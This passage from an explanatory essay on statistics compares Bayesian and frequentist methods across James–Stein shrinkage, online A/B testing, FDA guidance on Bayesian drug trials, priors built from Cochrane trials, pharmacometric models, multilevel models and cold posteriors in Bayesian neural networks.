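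Other analysts have changed the prior. *Learning from a lot* (2017) reports that a normal prior shrinks the estimates for extreme players too much, and that a mixture of normal distributions shrinks them slightly less. *In-season prediction of batting averages* (2008) considers players with unequal numbers of turns at bat. The standard extension of James–Stein shrinks all their estimates by the same factor, although a player with few turns needs more shrinkage than one with many. Some of the Bayesian and empirical Bayes alternatives predicted better.

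### Which estimates to combine

The theorem holds even when the quantities are unrelated. Vassend, Sober and Fitelson, in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, discuss an example in which a statistician adds the proportion of foreign cars in Chicago to the 18 batting averages. Shrinking all 19 still lowers the total expected error. If 40% of the cars in a sample are foreign, the estimate moves down towards the overall mean of about 27%. If the statistician instead records the 60% that are domestic, that figure also moves down. The theorem supports both estimates, even though they contradict each other by adding up to less than 100%.

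The guaranteed improvement in such cases may be very small. Suppose the laboratory adds an unrelated eleventh quantity to its ten objects, with an estimate 100 standard errors from zero. S rises from 20 to 10,020, and the factor rises from 0.6 to 0.9991. The total risk is still below that of the raw estimates, but the ten objects lose almost all the benefit of shrinking. To get a large improvement, someone has to judge which quantities are alike and what value they are likely to be near.

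Whether total error is the right criterion depends on who uses the estimates. Like Neyman, Bayarri and Berger (2004), in *The Interplay of Bayesian and Frequentist Analysis*, would average a method's accuracy over the different problems people use it on. That suits a laboratory with many objects to weigh, but a customer who owns only one of them may reasonably care about the error for that one. Vassend and colleagues note that if the true values are close enough together, shrinking also lowers the risk for each one separately, so the two criteria no longer conflict.

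Some frequentists reject the comparison altogether, because shrinkage estimators are biased and they think an estimator should aim at the true value. Vassend and colleagues answer that with finite data no estimator is likely to equal the true value exactly, so it is reasonable to prefer one with a smaller expected error. The choice still depends on what the analyst wants from the estimate.

### Shrinking without believing

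A Bayesian who considers the ten true values unrelated has no reason to shrink their estimates together. Vassend and colleagues show that the expected total loss then splits into ten terms, one for each object, and the best estimate for one object does not depend on the data for the others, even if the Bayesian cares only about the total. The James–Stein estimator nevertheless makes each estimate depend on the data for all ten objects. Vassend and colleagues conclude that a Bayesian who wants to use it in such a case must give up the idea that priors always represent rational degrees of belief.

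The frequentist has no such difficulty, because the theorem holds whatever the true values are. James–Stein is therefore a much better example of shrinkage without a prior than the fixed rule of taking four-fifths. Choosing its centre still resembles choosing the centre of a prior, but a bad choice only reduces the gain in total accuracy, while the same choice can make the fixed rule far worse than the raw estimates.

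## How the two schools' methods compare in applied work

Samaniego's students competed on average squared error. Applied researchers also use other criteria, and the choice of criterion can decide which method looks better. Suppose a company tests 1,000 changes to its website, of which 300 work. If each test has a 5% false-positive rate and detects 85% of the changes that work, the company will report 255 real improvements and 35 false ones. This means 12% of the reported improvements are false, even though the false-positive rate is 5%.

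Frequentists usually limit the chance that a change with no effect tests positive, here to 5%. Harrell, in *Goal-Driven Flexible Bayesian Design*, prefers to control the "chance that a positive result turns out to be nothing". That chance depends on how many of the changes work, which nobody knows before testing them, so Harrell's criterion needs a prior, unlike the 5% limit. If only 50 of the 1,000 changes worked, more than half of the reported improvements would be false.

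A company may care more about how much money its wrong decisions lose than about how many it makes. A method that estimates an effect accurately can still give intervals that are too narrow, or take too long to run.

### Online experiments

Companies test changes to their products by showing the old version (A) to some users and the new version (B) to others. In *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026), Schultzberg and Frånberg, who work on Spotify's testing platform, compare ways of analysing these tests.

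Analysts running A/B tests like to check the results as they arrive and stop once B looks better. With a flat prior, stopping when the posterior probability that B is better exceeds 95% is the same rule as stopping when the one-sided p-value falls below 5%. Schultzberg and Frånberg simulated tests with up to 5,000 users per version and no real difference, and B met this stopping rule in 30.3% of them. They note that several commercial platforms offer flat or nearly flat priors by default.

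The mixture sequential probability ratio test is a frequentist test that lets analysts check the results constantly as data arrive. Its statistic is exactly the Bayes factor for an effect against no effect, although frequentists call its prior a mixing distribution. The test rejects "no effect" when the Bayes factor reaches 20.

The threshold of 20 keeps the false-positive rate at or below 5% however often the analyst looks. The ratio starts at 1, and if there is no effect, its expected value after the next observation always equals its current value. The average ratio across tests that stop at 20 therefore can't exceed 1, as it would if more than one test in twenty reached 20. The argument works for any proper prior that the analyst fixes in advance, although a badly chosen one makes real effects harder to detect.

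For the metal weight, the laboratory's prior and its four readings give a ratio of 16.4 in favour of an error in the stamp, so under this test the laboratory would take more readings. An ordinary test of the same readings gives a p-value of 0.003. Being free to stop at any time requires a stricter threshold, which rises slowly with the number of readings. The average has to be 3.1 standard errors from zero after four readings and 3.5 after 400. This is one way to get the stricter threshold that Lyons wanted for particle physics.

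Schultzberg and Frånberg also ran 5,000 simulations comparing Bayes factors with two frequentist methods, group-sequential tests and confidence sequences. The simulations had at most 1,000 users per version and real effects of 0.2 standard deviations. In a group-sequential test, the analyst checks the data at planned times and must set a maximum sample size in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that stay valid however often the analyst checks the data.

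| Method | False positives | Real effects found | Average users per version when found | Squared error (×1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-sequential, 14 looks | 5.1% | 99.6% | 430 | 5.9 |
| Confidence sequence | 1.3% | 95.5% | 392 | 17.3 |
| Bayes factor, normal prior | 1.1% | 94.1% | 405 | 3.0 |
| Bayes factor, prior with the true settings | 0.3% | 89.9% | 478 | 2.7 |
| Bayes factor, prior from two unlike test programmes | 0.7% | 91.0% | 432 | 10.4 |

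The group-sequential test detected the most real effects but also had the most false positives, so part of its lead came from using the full 5% false-positive rate it was allowed. The Bayes factor methods with suitable priors gave the most accurate estimates because they reported the posterior mean, which shrinks the chance overestimates that tend to stop a test early. Schultzberg and Frånberg point out that a frequentist could also shrink the estimate after any of these tests. When the prior came from two unlike programmes, the Bayesian estimate was less accurate than the group-sequential test's unshrunk estimate, though the false-positive rate stayed low.

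A prior from past experiments also affects the error rates when each experiment measures several outcomes. Suppose 30% of past changes had an effect. The analyst computes 0.7 + 0.3 × (Bayes factor) and waits for the total to reach 20, which requires a Bayes factor of about 64. With ten outcomes per experiment, this kept the chance of any false positive to about 7%. But if the company had kept only its significant results, almost all past changes would seem to have worked. The required Bayes factor would fall to about 20, and the chance of any false positive would rise to about 20%. Collecting more records in the same way did not help.

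Changing the criterion can reverse the ranking. Some Bayesians stop a test when the expected loss from choosing the wrong version is small enough, and launch whichever version is ahead. If the versions are equally good, this rule launches B about half the time. In the simulations, it had the smallest loss when launching a useless change cost nothing, but once a launch cost more than about 2% of a typical real effect, a Bayes factor rule with a very low threshold of 2 did better.

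Schultzberg and Frånberg conclude that both schools use prior information and differ in whether they state it. One of their examples is the James–Stein estimator, which they say encodes a belief that effects are small. This claim goes too far, because the estimator's guarantee on total error holds even when the effects are large. The sequential test is a better example because its user has to write down a prior, though the user can trust the 5% limit without believing that prior. In these comparisons the tests were often identical, and the differences in accuracy came mostly from the prior used for the reported estimate.

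### What the US drug regulator asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a trial's evidence is good enough to approve a drug. In January 2026 it issued draft guidance for comment, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, whose recommendations are not binding. The guidance was still a draft in June, according to *FDA's Draft Guidance On Bayesian Methods* (2026) in the trade newsletter Clinical Leader. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, says the central message for companies is that they may use Bayesian methods but have to justify the design, the prior and the criterion for success.

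Frequentist trials almost always limit the chance of approving a useless drug to 2.5%. A Bayesian trial typically succeeds if the posterior probability of a large enough benefit exceeds a threshold, which the company can set so that the false-positive rate is also 2.5%. In its draft, the FDA considers setting the threshold this way suitable for complicated designs that change during the trial, and for priors that contain no outside information.

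Limiting false positives to 2.5% makes less sense when the prior contains results from earlier trials. Suppose a drug's estimated effect in adults was two standard errors above zero, and a trial in children will be equally precise. If the company uses the adult result as its prior, an estimate 0.77 standard errors above zero in children gives a 97.5% posterior probability that the drug works. If the drug does nothing in children, the trial will still produce an estimate at least that high 22% of the time. The company can restore the 2.5% rate by requiring a posterior probability of 99.7%, but then the children's estimate has to be 1.96 standard errors above zero, as it would without the adult data.

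The FDA draft therefore allows companies to agree on a different criterion with the agency. If the prior accurately summarises the earlier evidence, the company can use the posterior probability directly, or weigh the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one. The company then calculates how often a successful trial would correctly indicate that the drug works, which is close to Harrell's criterion. The draft recommends doing this calculation under several plausible priors, including pessimistic ones.

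In the example, the adult result alone gives a 97.7% probability that the drug works, so the drug would pass before any child had taken it. In its draft, the FDA warns about this problem and says companies will often need to discount the earlier data. If each adult counts as a quarter of a child, the children's estimate has to be at least 1.69 standard errors above zero, and the false-positive rate falls to 4.5%.

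The company should specify and justify the prior in the trial protocol. It should review all the relevant evidence, including evidence against the drug, and show that it did not pick the most favourable studies. It should also report how many patients' data the prior is equivalent to, and simulate what would happen if the new data contradicted it. Formal interviews with experts may help the company decide how heavily to discount earlier results. These steps answer much of Matloff's complaint about priors based on feelings, because a company can't simply assert that its drug will probably work.

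In 2022 the FDA approved Rebyota, a treatment to prevent repeated *C. difficile* infections, after a Bayesian phase 3 analysis that formally included data from a phase 2 trial. The practical difference between Bayesian and frequentist trials comes from the prior. With an uninformative prior and a threshold set for a 2.5% error rate, a Bayesian trial gives the same protection against false positives as a frequentist one.

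### Priors from thousands of past trials

Researchers can also build a prior from trials of other treatments. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (van Zwet, Schwab and Senn, 2020) takes one main result from each of 23,747 randomised trials in the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews and divides each estimated effect by its standard error. These ratios vary partly because the true effects differ and partly because of noise, which has a variance of 1 on this scale. Removing that noise from the distribution of the ratios gives an estimate of how the true effects are distributed.

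Half of the true effects were less than 0.84 standard errors from zero. A trial with an effect of that size has only a 13% chance of a significant result at the 5% level. Significant results therefore often depend on luck, and an estimate that is just significant exaggerates the true effect by a median factor of 1.7. The usual 95% confidence interval covers the true effect in 95% of all trials, but in far fewer of those whose estimates are well over two standard errors from zero.

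van Zwet and colleagues propose using the estimated distribution as a prior. Suppose a drug appears to lower blood pressure by 5 points, which is just significant. Their prior shrinks the estimate to about 3.2 points. *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (2020) does the same with 178 placebo-controlled phase 3 trials, in which the true effects were larger relative to the noise. That prior shrinks the 5 points only to about 4.3.

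Both priors come from data, and Neyman might have accepted either for a trial drawn at random from the collection behind it, but somebody must decide which collection a new trial belongs to. Van Zwet and colleagues expect objections from both schools. A frequentist may refuse to treat a new trial as one more draw from a database, and a Bayesian may know much more about the drug than the database average conveys. The prior will also shrink estimates too little if trials with disappointing results are missing from the database, which is also why a company should not estimate its prior from its successes alone.

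With more than 20,000 trials, uncertainty in the estimated prior variance hardly matters, which removes a common problem with empirical Bayes. The laboratory's estimate was very uncertain because it came from only ten objects. The differences among 5, 4.3 and 3.2 points come entirely from the prior.

### Drug levels in the blood

Pharmacometrics uses mathematical models to describe how drugs affect the body and how the body processes them. *Frequentist and Bayesian population pharmacometrics* (Cochrane, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compares two frequentist and two Bayesian fits of such a model. In the model, a drug enters the blood, passes back and forth between the blood and other tissue, and gradually leaves the body. The rates of these steps differ between patients, so the fit has to estimate both the typical rates and how much they vary.

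The basic simulation had 30 patients with ten measurements each. Cochrane and colleagues varied the number of patients, the number of measurements, the noise and the variation between patients, one at a time, with 30 simulated groups for each setting. The Bayesian fits used the same sampling algorithm with a weak prior and a more informative one.

| Criterion | Frequentist fits | Bayesian fits |
|---|---|---|
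| Error in the typical rates | Almost identical | Almost identical |
| Coverage of 95% intervals | Tended to fall below 95% | Higher |
| Variation between patients | Too low in every setting | Tended to be too high |
| Median time per fit | 3 to 4 seconds | About 18 seconds |

A researcher who wants only the typical rates would choose a frequentist method for its speed, while one who needs reliable intervals from a small study would probably choose a Bayesian method. The gap in coverage was noticeable with few patients or noisy measurements. Each coverage figure averages four parameters over 30 groups, or about 120 intervals, so differences of a few percentage points could be due to chance.

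Cochrane and colleagues also gave the frequentist fits an advantage by starting them at the true typical rates, while the Bayesian fits started from values based on the prior. None of the frequentist fits needed a second attempt. Of the 720 Bayesian fits, 15 did, and one of these never succeeded.

FOCEI, one of the frequentist methods, estimates each patient's rates as a posterior mode. The prior is the distribution of rates across patients, which the method estimates from the same data. Both schools therefore shrink each patient's estimated rates towards the typical values. The Bayesian fits add priors for the typical rates and for the variation between patients, and average over the uncertainty in those quantities.

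Cochrane and colleagues then fitted a model with two kinds of tissue besides the blood to real measurements from 65 healthy adults who had received the opioid remifentanil. The model does not specify which tissue is which, so it fits the data equally well with their labels swapped. The frequentist method reported one of the two solutions. The Bayesian method found both, and its software warned that the calculation had not converged. More informative priors removed the duplicate solution. Requiring one of the exchange rates to be larger than the other would also remove it, and a frequentist could use that rule too.

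With plenty of data, the two schools' intervals largely agreed, and the weak and informative priors gave nearly the same posteriors. In smaller samples, the results differed mostly because the methods handled uncertainty differently, and only the estimates of variation between patients visibly depended on the choice of prior.

### When a multilevel model estimates no variation

The drug model is a multilevel model, in which each patient, school or hospital has its own parameters and these follow a common distribution. In his blog post *An economist wrote in*, Gelman answers an economist who saw no reason to fit such models with Bayesian methods. Gelman agrees that a non-Bayesian can copy any Bayesian method by taking a summary of the posterior and calling it an estimator. But he complains that the usual frequentist procedures regularise too little and give noisy estimates of how much the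 groups vary.

In the comments, the textbook author Richard McElreath says that his colleagues' frequentist software often estimates a variance of zero or a correlation of exactly 1 or −1, and doesn't converge "half the time". To make it converge, they simplify the model, for example by assuming that two effects are uncorrelated. McElreath calls this covert regularisation. He blames the problems on the algorithms rather than on frequentist philosophy.

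Maximum likelihood often estimates the variance between groups as zero when there are few groups. Suppose an analyst compares five hospitals, where each hospital's estimate has a noise variance of 1 and the true values vary between hospitals with a variance of ½. The maximum likelihood estimate of the variance between hospitals is zero if the average squared distance of the estimates from their mean is less than the noise variance. This happens about half the time, and the analyst then gives all five hospitals the same estimate, although their true values differ. With 50 hospitals it would happen only about 4% of the time. Gelman likewise says that the standard procedures work well as the number of groups becomes very large.

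A posterior mean avoids the zeros, but with five hospitals it depends heavily on the prior. The FDA draft warns that when the data contain little information about a parameter, even a supposedly uninformative prior can strongly affect its estimate.

The pharmacometric simulations support part of the complaint. The frequentist methods underestimated the variation between patients in every setting, even with 100 patients. They converged, but they started from the true values and fitted a fairly simple model to data from at least ten patients. McElreath's "half the time" is his impression of his colleagues' work, so it doesn't establish how often such failures occur. Another commenter pointed out that Bayesian software also tends to produce warnings on the first attempt.

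Gelman asks why frequentists think it acceptable to report the peak of a likelihood but not to average over it. If good performance were the only aim, he sees no reason to favour the peak. He suspects they want every conclusion to come from the data at hand, because maximum likelihood needs no prior and averaging does. A commenter, Ram, replied that frequentists will use any procedure that performs well across a range of situations, whatever it is called. On that view, a frequentist could adopt the Bayesian estimate for the five hospitals after checking that it performs well. Averaging over the unknown variance prevents the zero estimates, and the prior determines how large the estimate is when there are few groups.

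### Neural networks and cold posteriors

People who train neural networks usually add weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights (the network's parameters). This is the ridge penalty, so they are looking for the posterior mode under a normal prior. A Bayesian neural network instead averages the predictions of many sets of weights from across the posterior. If the prior and likelihood were right and the calculation exact, this average should predict better than any single set of weights.

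Wenzel and colleagues reported in 2020 that neural networks often predict better when researchers artificially narrow the posterior, which is called the cold posterior effect. To narrow it, researchers raise its density to the power 1/T, with the temperature T below 1, and rescale the result. For the metal weight, a temperature of 0.1 leaves the estimate at 2.4 and reduces the posterior variance from 0.8 to 0.08.

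Changing the temperature of the posterior does not move its peak, so weight decay gives the same network at every temperature. Someone who uses weight decay has therefore not said how uncertain they are about the weights.

A prior, unlike a penalty, should also match the average of the posteriors it produces across many data sets. For example, if the errors of many metal weights follow a laboratory's prior with a variance of 4, and each posterior has a variance of 0.8, the posterior means will have a variance of 3.2. Averaging the posteriors then gives back a distribution with a variance of 4. The usual prior for neural networks would fail this test. Its density is highest where every network weight is zero, but such a network gives the same output for every input, so the posterior density there is tiny for almost any real data set. This suggests that the prior describes useful networks poorly,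 even if it works well as a penalty. The test needs data from many different tasks, though, because repeated weighings of a single object would fail it even under a correct prior.

A poor prior is only one possible explanation of the cold posterior effect. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) reviews several others. The likelihood may be wrong, because people select and clean the images in standard data sets. Researchers also add altered copies of the images during training, and a 2021 study found that this largely explained the effect in its experiments. A 2022 study found that the effect could persist when the model allowed for the altered copies. The calculation may also be inaccurate, since nobody can compute the exact posterior of a large network. One common approximation can make predictions too uncertain,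 and a low temperature then compensates.

Colder posteriors have also helped in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. *Priors Matter* (2025) tested five temperatures on a set of small Atari-style games, with 50 runs of each, and found clearly better performance at lower temperatures. This is surprising because the method relies partly on its estimates of uncertainty, which a cold posterior makes too small by design.

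Cheng and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the prior from that of the calculation. They trained networks on three standard image datasets without adding altered copies of the images. For each of several approximation methods, they tested normal, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t priors at temperatures from 1 down to one ten-millionth, running each combination three times. The Cauchy and Student-t priors allow much larger weights than a normal prior.

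The choice of prior had little effect on accuracy or the best temperature, while the approximation method had much more. Methods that treat the posterior as independent normal distributions, one for each weight, showed a strong cold posterior effect. A method that builds a normal approximation around the posterior mode gave varying results. Cheng and colleagues advise choosing the approximation carefully and tuning the temperature on held-out data before spending much time on simple priors.

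Their results don't show that the normal prior is good. All four priors were simple distributions with fixed settings. Fortuin and colleagues had found in 2022, using slower and more accurate calculations, that priors better suited to a network's design could improve predictions and change the strength of the effect. With the faster approximations, most of the difference came from the calculation. A temperature chosen on held-out data is also another tuning setting and, like a frequentist's λ, doesn't express a belief.
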